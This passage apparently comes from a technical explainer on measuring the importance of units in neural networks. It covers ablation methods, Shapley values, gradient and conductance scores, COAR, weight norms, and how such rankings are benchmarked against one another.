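Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, across a million tokens (words or parts of words). On average, it made up for only part of the removed head's contribution, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it made up for more than the head had contributed, so removing a useful head raised the correct token's score.

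Some of the repair, possibly 30%, came from a rescaling step. These models divide their final activations by a number that reflects the overall size of those activations. Removing a head usually makes this number smaller, which amplifies everything else. If the correct word's score is 10 and the amplification is 2%, the score regains 0.2 points. Rushing and Nanda examined one head on the tokens where it contributed most. Amplification followed resampling on 91% of those tokens, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on all of them.

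This mechanism matters little for the channel scores in VGG-16. The original network has no such rescaling step, and multiplying all class scores by the same positive number wouldn't change which is highest. Substitution within a layer is more relevant, and Safaai and colleagues' experiments on rebuilding removed channels suggest it is common in convolutional networks.

### What retraining measures

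Retraining after an ablation lets the network compensate far more, so it tests whether the network *can* do without the unit. In the toy network, retraining could repair every removal in the table. After C is removed, lowering the constant from 0.25 to −0.25 would restore perfect accuracy. After A and B are both removed, training could give D an outgoing weight of 1, and D would go from having no effect to being essential even though its activation had not changed. Only removing A, B and D together would do permanent damage, because no other unit in the layer carries information about the class.

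Optimal ablation acts like a very limited form of retraining, because fixing a unit at a constant has much the same effect as deleting it and adjusting the biases in the next layer. That adjustment can make up for losing C, but not for losing A and B together. Full retraining is the right test for an engineer who plans to retrain the network after pruning it.

### Shapley values: averaging over orders

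The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's reward among its members. Applied to units, it replaces the single question of what happens when this unit is missing with an average over many states of the network. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put the units in some order and remove all of them, for instance by setting them to zero.
2. Restore them one at a time in that order.
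3. Record how much accuracy changes when each unit returns.
4. Repeat for every possible order and average each unit's changes.

As a formula, with V(S) for the accuracy when only the units in S are intact:

Shapley value of i = average over all orders of [V(S and i) − V(S)], where S is the set of units restored before i

With all units set to zero, the toy network assigns every image to the class and gets 50% right. Accuracy rises to 100% once C and at least one of A and B are restored. Restoring D never changes the accuracy, so its value is 0 and we only need to consider the orders in which A, B and C are restored.

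| Order of return | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 8.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 |

The values add up to 50, the difference between the intact network and the fully ablated one. A and B got no credit under single-unit zeroing but now get some, and they get equal amounts because they are interchangeable.

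Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula by its properties. A unit that never changes the outcome gets zero, interchangeable units get the same value, and a unit's value for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its values for each. Only the Shapley value has all these properties and divides the whole performance among the units.

Computing Shapley values still requires choosing what replaces a removed unit. If the removed units in the toy network are set to their mean instead of zero, the Shapley values become 25, 25, 0 and 0, so C drops from the highest score to 0. Li and Janson note that researchers can combine Shapley averaging with any kind of ablation, including their own.

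Heavy redundancy still lowers the scores of the redundant units. If the toy network had ten copies of A instead of two units, each copy would get about 0.45 points under zero ablation. All ten together would get only 4.5, and C would get the other 45.5. The network would depend on the group as much as before, but the return of a copy would make a difference in a smaller share of the orders.

### Neuron Shapley and its shortcuts

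Calculating the values exactly is impractical for a real network, because the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Ghorbani and Zou estimated them for all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean and did not retrain the network.

The first shortcut is to sample random orders instead of using all of them. The second is to start from the full network, remove filters one by one, and stop when performance falls below a threshold. The remaining filters' contributions in that order are counted as zero. Stopping early reduced the computation by almost 90%, which suggests that Inception-v3 usually failed after losing about 10% of its filters. The estimates therefore mostly measure the effect of removing a filter while most of the others are still in place.

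The third shortcut treats the search for the top 100 filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. The algorithm maintains a confidence interval for each filter and keeps sampling only those whose interval still includes the 100th-largest value. In a smaller network, this needed about a tenth as many samples as plain sampling for most filters, and the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) later reused the sampling and bandit methods for networks that learn a series of tasks.

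Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Many of the top 100 were in early layers.

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for single classes, after excluding the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top ten filters for "carousel" lowered the share of carousels that the network recognised to 20%. In the four classes they show, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value did more damage than removing those ranked highest by single-filter ablation. This test suits the Shapley value because it removes many filters together, and the Shapley value averages a filter's effect over combined removals. Single-filter ablation is by definition the right measure for predicting what removing one filter does to the intact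 network.

The outcome can be something other than accuracy on a standard test set. Ghorbani and Zou took a network that classified faces by gender and scored its filters on a set of faces balanced by gender and skin colour. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. They appear to have chosen the filters and measured the gain on the same faces, so the improvement on new faces might be smaller.

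A version of this gender network trained with dropout had Shapley values closer to zero, as one would expect if more filters had backups. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values still destroyed its performance.

### Shapley values and the size of weights

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of averaging, which they called multi-perturbation Shapley-value analysis. They extended it to outputs with many parts, so that a unit in an image generator gets a separate value for each pixel. They also used it to study how regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, affects how work is divided among units.

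That experiment used 30 networks, each with a hidden layer of 200 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits. Ten were trained with an L1 penalty, ten with an L2 penalty and ten with neither. Neurons were removed by setting them to zero. The penalties had made the networks rely mostly on a small share of their neurons. Without the top 40 neurons, accuracy fell to chance in the penalised networks, but only to 50% in the others. Removing the other 160 made no difference to the penalised networks and slightly harmed the unpenalised ones.

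Dixit and colleagues then compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needs, and rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, it was high at every size.

One explanation they offer is that penalties push unneeded weights towards zero and leave the essential neurons with large ones. If so, much of the correlation may come from the difference between working and idle neurons. A high correlation would then show that small weights identify neurons that can be removed, but not that weight size ranks the working neurons correctly.

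The same study applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts. With only 1,000 random orders, the calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing the 70 experts with the lowest values for arithmetic lowered the score on school maths problems by 14 points, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing many experts with low individual values can therefore noticeably reduce performance. Dixit and colleagues caution that individual values can't be used to identify which units overlap, and suggest analysing pairs instead.

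### How much the substitute matters in practice

The toy network is an extreme case, and in language models zero and mean ablation often lead to similar conclusions. Li and Subramani (2026) compared the two in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they used two gradient-based methods to find the most important parts of the model, either individual neurons or whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They then removed the parts found for one task and measured how much accuracy fell on that task and on each of the other tasks.

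When the ablated neurons were those in the top 10% for at least half of a task's examples, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 for the sets from one method and 0.80 for the sets from the other. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.98 when neurons had to recur more often, and between 0.90 and 0.97 for heads and blocks.

The study's main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. Sets of neurons were specific to their task. When one of the two gradient methods was used to choose the neurons, removing a task's own set lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's set under zero ablation, and by 36.1 points more under mean ablation. Sets of heads and blocks were hardly specific, with gaps of 0.7 and 1.6 points. The method used to find the sets made a larger difference than the type of ablation. For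 the same task, the neurons chosen by the two gradient methods overlapped by only 0.16, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set.

These correlations come from removing entire sets of neurons, typically hundreds or thousands at a time, so they don't show that zero and mean ablation would rank single neurons alike. A set may contain some units that behave like A and others that behave like C, and their opposite biases could partly cancel. A correlation of 0.80 also means that the drop from one kind of ablation accounts for only 64% of the variance in the drop from the other.

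Zero ablation and mean ablation give more similar results when units' mean activations are closer to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most involved in various grammatical phenomena from seven language models. In five of the models, mean activations were so close to zero that the two interventions were almost identical, and the resulting performance drops correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2, where means often differ clearly from zero.

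Convolutional units after ReLU are probably more like those in GPT-2. Their activations can't be negative, so every unit that is ever active has a mean above zero. The high correlations in most language models are therefore weak evidence that the choice of how to remove a channel is harmless in VGG-16.

Zero ablation can rank individual components noticeably differently from other substitutes, even where conclusions about large groups stay the same. Li and Janson compared each substitute with a reference method that replaces a component's value with its value from a nearly identical sentence with different names, which keeps the inserted information consistent with the rest of the input. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the best constant.

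## Estimating importance from gradients, fitted models and weights

Ablating units one at a time takes a separate pass over the images for each unit, whereas gradients give a score for every unit at once. Persand (2022), in *Improving Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks*, estimates that computing gradients takes as long as three forward passes, because a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one. Scores based on weights need no images. Both gradient-based and weight-based scores can be badly wrong about individual units. A newer method fits a model to the results of many random ablations. It takes more computation than ablating each unit once, but it is much better at predicting what happens when many units are missing together.

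### Gradient times activation

Let F be the network's score for a class and a the activation of one unit at one position. For a small change δ in the activation, the score changes by about δ times the gradient ∂F/∂a. Setting the activation to zero is a change of −a, so the score lost is approximately

F(a) − F(0) ≈ a × ∂F/∂a

The estimate for a whole channel is the sum of the products over all positions, of which conv5_3 has 196. Replacing a with the difference between a and the mean estimates the effect of mean ablation instead.

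In the toy network, where the score is A + B − 0.5C + 0.25, this estimate is exact because the score is a weighted sum. On an image of the class, the estimate is 1 for A and B, −0.5 for C and 0 for D. The zero correctly shows that D has no effect on the score, which no correlational ranking could show. But the estimates don't predict the accuracy drops, which were 50 points for C and zero for A and B. Accuracy changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere, and gradient methods have to estimate changes in a score or a loss instead.

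Real networks are also nonlinear, and the gradient gives only the slope at the current activation. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, give the example of a saturated unit. The unit outputs y = 2x, and the network outputs min(y, 1). When x = 1, y is 2 and a slight change in y has no effect on the network's output, so the gradient and gradient times activation are both zero. Yet setting y to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

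The estimate can also be far too large. Suppose the unit outputs 1.1 and the network outputs the amount by which the unit exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. The gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1.1, but zeroing the unit lowers the network's output by only 0.1.

### Following a unit from a black image to the real one

One remedy is to look at gradients along a path instead of at a single point. Start from a baseline, usually a black image, and brighten it in small steps until it becomes the real photograph. With α running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, two scores use this path:

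internal influence(y) = ∫ ∂F/∂y dα

conductance(y) = ∫ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

Internal influence is the average gradient along the path. Conductance, introduced by Dhamdhere and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at each step by how much the unit's activation changed in that step and adds up the results. A channel's conductance is the sum over all its positions.

For the saturated unit, y rises from 0 to 2 along the path. The gradient is 1 in the first half, where y rises by 1, and 0 in the second half. Conductance is therefore 1, which is correct, and internal influence is 0.5. The table also includes the overshooting unit and a unit that lowers the output.

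| Network with one unit y | Output lost by zeroing y | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, output is the smaller of y and 1, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = x, output is the larger of y − 1 and 0, x = 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| y = −x, output is y, x = 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first two rows correct small errors in the paper, which prints a maximum instead of a minimum for the saturated unit, and an input just below 1 instead of just above 1 for the overshooting unit. In the last row, internal influence has the wrong sign because it leaves out the change in the unit's own activation, which was negative here.

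Conductance is right in all three rows partly because each layer has only one unit. The conductances of a layer's units always add up to the difference between the network's output on the photograph and on the baseline, so a single unit's conductance must equal that difference. When a layer has several units, this rule determines only the sum of their conductances.

Conductance can justifiably differ from single-unit ablation when units are redundant. Suppose two units rise together from 0 to 1 along the path, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so single-unit ablation gives each of them 0, as does gradient times activation. Conductance gives each of them 0.5, which is also their Shapley value under zero ablation.

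The choice of baseline matters in the same way as the choice of substitute in an ablation. If unit C in the toy network is on even for a black image, its activation doesn't change along the path, so its conductance is zero, although zeroing it does more damage than zeroing any other unit.

### How closely these scores match ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the importance scores on an Inception network with 5,484 filters, using 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one by one, and recorded how much the predicted class's score fell. They repeated this for the other measures, apparently using each measure's own top ten. They ran a similar test on a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

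| Score | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, review network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient with a large step. In the example of the capped pair of units, ablation and gradient times activation both give each unit a score of zero, so a method that splits the credit between the units does worse on the test. The similarity is an advantage, though, for someone who only wants a substitute for single-unit ablation that takes less compute.

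If each measure was tested on its own ten filters, the four Inception correlations describe different sets of filters. They also can't show whether a measure missed an important filter, because the calculation excluded filters outside the top ten.

The correlation in the review network is negative because internal influence omits the factor for how far the input moved from the baseline. The numbers that represent words in this network are mostly negative, so omitting that factor reverses many of the signs.

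Conductance did better than internal influence at choosing groups of filters. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change Inception's prediction, and removing ten or fewer was enough for 97 of the 100 images. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

Conductance also did best in a feature-selection test. The researchers made four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five kinds of boat or five unrelated objects. They picked a few filters with each measure and trained a simple classifier on those filters' activations. With five filters, the classifier's average accuracy was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation, 48.5% for internal influence and 46.5% for activation alone. With 20 filters, the top two measures were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%, a small difference for test sets of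 about 100 images each.

The feature selection test is good evidence that high-conductance filters carry information about a class. It doesn't test whether the original network uses that information, so even unit D would do well. The removal experiment is better evidence that the network depends on these filters.

### Fitting a model to many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, take a different approach. They ask for scores that predict the effect of removing any set of units, and they learn those scores from examples. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), has three steps for each image:

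1. Ablate a random subset of the filters and record the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.
2. Repeat this many times with new random subsets.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which filters were left intact.

The fitted model has the form

margin ≈ b + sum of w(i) over the intact filters

The weight w(i) is filter i's importance for that image. The filter supports the correct answer if w(i) is positive and works against it if w(i) is negative. Shah and colleagues ablate a filter by setting its weights to zero.

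For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they removed a random 1,136 of the 22,720 filters (5%) and did this 100,000 times. On new random subsets of the same size, the predicted margins had an average correlation of 0.65 with the real ones. Leave-one-out, which ablates each filter separately and adds up the effects, was the best of the other methods, at 0.34. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations on this network and on the two others tested.

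These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.79 that Dhamdhere and colleagues found for conductance. They removed filters one at a time from a set of ten top filters, whereas Shah and colleagues removed over a thousand at once, chosen from the whole network. The effects of so many removals interact, and a score calculated on the intact network doesn't account for those interactions.

COAR also has an advantage in this test because it is trained on removals of the same kind. But it isn't limited to the subset size it was trained on. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 for subsets of 10%, the size used to train COAR, and 0.68 for subsets of 15%.

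COAR's 100,000 ablations are more than four times the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs, which makes it a poor shortcut. However, Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the other methods with two to five times fewer ablations, so it can be the better choice for a similar amount of computation.

A linear model can't represent redundancy properly. Suppose each unit in the pair whose sum is capped at 1 is removed 5% of the time. The output falls only when both are missing, so the fitted weights are about 0.05 each. The model predicts that removing both lowers the output by 0.1, but the output actually falls by 1. If each unit were removed half the time, the weights would be 0.5 and the prediction would be correct. COAR scores therefore depend on how much of the network is usually removed. A correlation of 0.65 also leaves more than half of the variance in the margin unexplained.

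The scores are still accurate enough to find filters that matter to one class. Shah and colleagues compared each filter's weights on images of chain-link fences with its weights on other images, and removed the eight filters across the whole network with the clearest difference. Accuracy on "chain-link fence" fell from 66% to 20%, while accuracy overall and on the other classes barely changed. Bau and colleagues found the same pattern for ski resorts, using filters from a single layer.

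They also used the scores to repair mistakes. In a network that recognises attributes of celebrities' faces, accuracy was 47% on the group of people for whom it performed worst. Removing 26 filters raised this to 85% but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%.

### Weight size

The simplest score of all is the L1 norm of a filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights:

L1 norm = Σ |w|

The L1 norm of a filter is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both measures are based on the idea that a filter with small weights produces a weak feature map, which can't affect later layers much.

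A weakness of this idea is that later layers can amplify a weak map. If we multiply a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divide the weights that the next layer applies to its output by 10, a ReLU network's predictions stay exactly the same, but the filter's L1 norm becomes ten times as large. Gradient times activation doesn't change, because the activation is ten times as large and the gradient is a tenth as large. Penalising large weights during training discourages such lopsided scaling, which may partly explain why Dixit and colleagues found weight size a better guide in penalised networks.

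Weight size carries some information about importance. Zhou and colleagues found that the L1 norm correlated with damage to both overall and single-class accuracy. Researchers have proposed several refinements, but these tend to rank filters similarly. *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network* (Huang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) compared the L1 and L2 norms with two scores that measure how far a filter is from the others in its layer. In most layers, the Spearman correlations between these four measures were above 0.9. In the third convolutional layer of VGG-16, the first eight filters to remove were the same under all four measures.

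Huang and colleagues explain this by observing that the weights in a trained layer look roughly like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero. When a filter has hundreds or thousands of such weights, its L1 norm is close to a fixed multiple of its L2 norm. The centre of all the filters is also close to zero, so a filter's distance from the centre is nearly the same as its L2 norm. Agreement between these four scores is therefore not independent evidence that any of them is right.

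The L1 and L2 norms may no longer agree when a ranking covers several layers, because the L1 norm grows in proportion to the number of weights and the L2 norm only with the square root of that number. Suppose filters in one layer have 576 weights each and filters in another have 4,608, but typical weights in the first layer are four times as large. The second layer's filters then have the larger L1 norms, but the first layer's filters have the larger L2 norms.

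Under the bell-curve model, the scores within a layer are also nearly equal. For filters with 4,608 weights, the standard deviation of the L2 norm is about 1% of its mean. Huang and colleagues conclude that the L1 norm separates filters better, but they divide the variance by the mean, and that ratio depends on the scale of the scores. The standard deviation of the L1 norm is also about 1% of its mean.

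They doubt that such scores measure importance at all. In a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, they removed a random 10% of the filters in each layer, where the L2 norms were nearly equal, and retrained the network. Over 20 repetitions, accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 72.7%, although by their scores all the choices should have been equally good. This is fairly weak evidence, because retraining the same pruned network twice can also give slightly different results, and they don't report in the main text how much those results differ. The near ties are a better reason for doubt, since a ranking of almost equal numbers may be little help in choosing which filter to remove.

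### Single weights instead of whole filters

Chen and colleagues tested whether larger individual weights are more important. They set each weight to zero in turn, recorded the change in accuracy, and compared the 10% of weights that mattered most with the 10% that were largest. The two groups overlapped by slightly more than 25% at best.

Random groups would overlap by 10%, so large weights are about two and a half times as likely as average to be among the important ones. The true overlap may be higher, because noise in either ranking lowers the measured overlap. Chen and colleagues point out that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the importance ranking is mostly noise.

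When Chen and colleagues changed many weights together, the size of the weights mattered a great deal. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random 10%. Setting the largest 10% to zero reduced accuracy to about chance, and 20 epochs of retraining didn't restore it. Most of this lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. When they removed other bands within the top 10%, the network recovered almost completely.

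None of this shows how well the L1 norm ranks channels. A filter in conv5_3 has 4,608 weights, and its norm depends on all of them, so a filter with a low norm could still contain a crucial weight. Removing a filter also deletes an entire feature map, rather than the single connection lost when a weight is removed.

### Scores for pruning

Many pruning methods use a gradient formula that is close to gradient times activation but estimates the change in the loss, L, instead of a class score. Zeroing an activation a changes the loss by approximately

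−a × ∂L/∂a + ½a² × ∂²L/∂a²

The last term accounts for the curvature of the loss. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Including it wouldn't correct the estimate for the saturated unit, because the output is completely flat around the current activation, so the curvature is zero too.

Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2019), in *A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs*, noticed that most published scores are built from four interchangeable choices:

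- **Input:** the channel's weights or its activations.
- **Formula for each number:** for example the number itself, its gradient, or one of the estimates above.
- **Way of combining the numbers:** for example adding them, or adding their absolute values or squares.
- **Scaling:** for example dividing by the number of weights, or by the total score of the layer.

The L1 norm adds the absolute values of a channel's weights, without scaling. Persand and colleagues varied the quantity used, the way it is combined and the scaling to build 396 scores, most of them new. Persand's later thesis tested 308 scores on nine combinations of network and dataset. The pruning procedure repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring channel and briefly retrained the network, until test accuracy had fallen by 5%.

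Scores that use gradients were the best or tied for the best in seven of the nine cases, and scores that use only the weights were the best in two. The best formula was different each time, and some of the margins were smaller than the uncertainty. For example, for AlexNet on a version of ImageNet with small images, the best weight score removed 55.4% (±7 points) of the convolutional weights, and the best gradient score removed 51.7% (±5 points).

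The choice of scaling and the way values were summed had a surprisingly large effect. In one comparison, changing only the scaling lowered the average share of weights removed by nearly 20 percentage points. Summing signed values also tended to work badly, and much worse than summing absolute values or squares. Two papers that both use "a Taylor score" may therefore rank the same channels quite differently.

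Absolute values and squares suit pruning, where the aim is to find channels whose removal changes the loss as little as possible. They are less suitable for explaining a class, because they discard the sign of a unit's effect. A unit that raises the ski resort score by 2 would be rated as important as one that lowers it by 2.

Retraining also hides differences between importance scores, because enough of it can compensate for a poor choice of channels to remove. *C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025) compared scores on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer without any retraining, and averaged accuracy over all levels of pruning, from none to complete. The average was 39.8 for conductance and 40.3 for internal influence, compared with 29.1 for weight size and 27.4 for random removal. On ResNet-50, however, random removal averaged 30.8, higher than the other three.

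Bauvin and colleagues' own method measures the effect of cutting each unit's outgoing connections. It removes the unit at once unless the cut significantly harms performance on at least one class, then tests the next unit on the reduced network. It scored 80.3 on ResNet-50. When they used the same measurements to rank all the units in advance, the score was only 42.3. Much of the benefit therefore comes from measuring again as the network shrinks, because a unit that was dispensable at first may become essential once its substitutes are gone.

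### Measuring what no other unit can supply

Another way to deal with substitutes is to ask how much information would disappear with a unit. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, define a unit's vulnerability score as

v(i) = I(unit i; label | all other units in the layer) / I(all units in the layer; label)

The numerator is the information that unit i adds about the label beyond what the other activations in the layer provide. The denominator is the information in the whole layer. If two units are exact copies, both score 0. Like a correlational ranking, the score needs only recorded activations and labels, but it accounts for redundancy.

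Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten small networks to read MNIST's handwritten digits. Three hidden layers in each network had five neurons each, and every neuron in them could take only eight values. The researchers set each of these neurons to zero in turn and compared the loss of accuracy with the neuron's vulnerability score. The Spearman correlation was 0.72 over all 150 neurons. It was 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers, so differences between layers don't fully explain it. Weight norms, activation statistics and first-order gradient scores mostly failed to predict the loss of accuracy in the same networks.

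There is a theoretical reason to expect this relationship. If a neuron carries information that no other neuron has, later layers can't recover that information once the neuron is removed, however well they are trained, so accuracy must fall by at least a certain amount. But removing a neuron with a score of 0 can still cause damage, because the later layers have fixed weights and may not use the remaining copy of its information. Unit C in the toy network is an extreme case, because it carries no information at all.

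The score is unlikely to work for a layer like conv5_3. With 512 units, almost every image produces its own pattern of activations, so any 511 units will usually be enough to identify the label, and every unit scores close to 0. Gutknecht and colleagues found this in a network that compresses and reconstructs photographs of faces. Its layers had between 128 and 2,048 activations, and vulnerability was zero in all of them, apart from numerical error.

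## How importance measures are compared and why there is no standard benchmark

Researchers usually test an importance measure by comparing its ranking of a network's units with a reference ranking, which they treat as the truth. They have not agreed on one reference, and the choice often determines which measure looks best. As of December 2026, researchers in recent studies of image networks still mostly build their own tests, so a correlation of 0.5 in one paper may be a better result than 0.7 in another.

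### The steps of a comparison

A comparison has four steps:

1. Choose the units, the outcome and the reference. For example, the reference could be the drop in accuracy on "ski resort" when each of the 512 units in conv5_3 is set to zero.
2. Rank the same units with the measure under test.
3. Calculate how well the two rankings agree.
4. Compare the result with what chance would produce, and with the highest value that noise in the reference allows.

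For the third step, the Spearman correlation takes all the units into account. If d is the difference between a unit's two ranks, n is the number of units and there are no ties, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Top-k overlap is the number of units that appear in the first k places of both rankings. Researchers report it as a share of k or as intersection over union (IoU), the number of units in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of 20 that share ten units overlap by 50%, but their IoU is 10/30, or 0.33.

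Spearman correlation and top-k overlap can rank the same two measures in opposite orders. Suppose one measure orders 512 units exactly as the reference does, except that it puts the ten most damaging units in the last ten places. Its Spearman correlation is still 0.89, although it misses all ten of the units that matter most. Suppose a second measure gets the top 20 exactly right and orders the other 492 at random. Its Spearman correlation is about 0.11.

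Something like the first case occurs in practice. *ISCS* (2025) compares the number of bits each channel uses in an image-compression network with the loss of image quality when that channel is removed. The two correlate positively on all three measures of quality, but a few channels that use very few bits matter a great deal, and anyone who relied on the correlation to choose which channels to remove would delete them.

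Overlap is a better score for finding the few units that matter most for a class than Spearman correlation, which is better when the whole order is needed. But in a layer like conv5_3, most units probably have very little effect on accuracy for a given class when removed, so the order of the lower few hundred may be largely noise.

Removal curves don't require a full reference ranking. Researchers plot the network's accuracy as they remove more of the top-ranked units, or they keep only the top-ranked units and remove the rest. Melander and colleagues plot one curve for the target class and one for a different class. Their score is the area between the curves divided by the area under the other class's curve. If removing 2% of channels leaves the target class with 40% of its original accuracy and the other class with 90%, and removing 4% leaves them with 10% and 80%, the areas under the curves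 are 1.9 and 3.6, and the score is (3.6 − 1.9)/3.6 = 0.47.

The second curve is important because a measure could do well on the first by picking units that every class depends on. However, curves show little about how well a measure orders the units within its list. If 20 units are removed together, the result is the same whichever one the measure ranked first.

### What chance and noise would give

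Two random lists of 20 units drawn from the same 512 share 20 × 20/512 = 0.78 units on average, or an IoU of about 0.02. They share three or more about 4% of the time and four or more about 0.5% of the time. So two measures that share four of their top 20 units are probably detecting some common property, even though the other 16 units on each list differ.

The overlap expected by chance grows quickly with the length of the lists. Antverg and Belinkov compared lists of 100 neurons out of 768. At that length, two random lists would share 13 neurons on average, and three would share 1.7. The Probeless lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70.

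Random rankings of n units have an average Spearman correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.044 for 512 units. This baseline can be too easy to beat. Suppose half of the units in a layer never activate, and two measures both rank these idle units last but otherwise order the units at random. Their Spearman correlation would be about 0.75, although neither measure distinguishes between active units. Calculating the correlation among active units only is safer.

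Noise sets a limit in the other direction. A ranking by class accuracy drop depends partly on which photographs happen to be in the test set, and no measure can be expected to predict that part. Split-half reliability estimates how large it is. The researcher divides the images into two halves, ranks the units separately on each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Since the full set has twice as many images as each half, its reliability is higher:

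reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

The highest correlation to expect between a measure and the reference is then

ceiling = √(reliability of the reference × reliability of the measure)

The validation set that Bau and colleagues used for VGG-16 has 100 images per class. Suppose that the units' true accuracy drops for a class have a standard deviation of 1 point, and that removing any unit switches 4% of the answers between right and wrong. Chance would then add an error with a standard deviation of about 2 points to each measured drop. Drops measured on two halves of the images would correlate at only 0.11, and the reliability of the full set would be 0.2. Even a perfect measure of importance would correlate at only about 0.45 with the measured drops. With 1,000 images for the class, this maximum would rise to 0.85.

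The 1 point and the 4% are invented, but they show why a correlation of 0.4 could be either near-perfect or poor. The formulas apply strictly to Pearson correlations and only roughly to Spearman. They also assume that the errors in the measure and the reference are independent. If researchers calculate both on the same photographs, any unrepresentative ones can skew both and make the agreement look better than it is, so they should use separate photographs for each.

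### The reference can decide the winner

A test based on ablating single units favours scores that approximate the effect of single-unit ablation. That is why gradient times activation did better than conductance in Dhamdhere and colleagues' correlation test, even though conductance was better at finding filters to remove together.

A common test in language models is to train a new classifier on the activations of the top-ranked neurons and see how well it predicts a concept such as "noun". This test favours rankings that themselves come from classifiers. Fan and colleagues tried it on BERT, a language model with 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers. With 30 neurons, the classifier's accuracy was 95% when a ridge probe chose them, 93% for a lasso probe, 92% for Probeless, and 91% for a ranking by IoU between high activations and the concept. Thirty random neurons gave 81%, and 100 random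 neurons gave 92%, so a classifier can do well with almost any selection if it has enough neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov showed that such a test also mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. They tested a linear and a Gaussian classifier with seven rankings: the three described earlier, their reverses, and a random one. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer in the multilingual model M-BERT. In almost half of them, every normal ranking scored above the random one and every reversed ranking scored below it, as they should.

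In the remaining cases, the choice of classifier could affect performance more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. At other times, the Gaussian classifier did so badly that the linear one outperformed it using a random or reversed ranking. A fair test therefore has to use the same classifier for every ranking. Even then, the best ranking depended on the number of neurons, with the Gaussian ranking best for small sets and the linear ranking best for large ones.

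The Gaussian classifier succeeded partly by memorising. Antverg and Belinkov gave each word a random label and trained the classifiers to predict it, which is possible only by memorising each word's label. Once the sets of neurons were large enough, the difference between accuracy on the real task and on this control task was consistently smaller for the Gaussian classifier.

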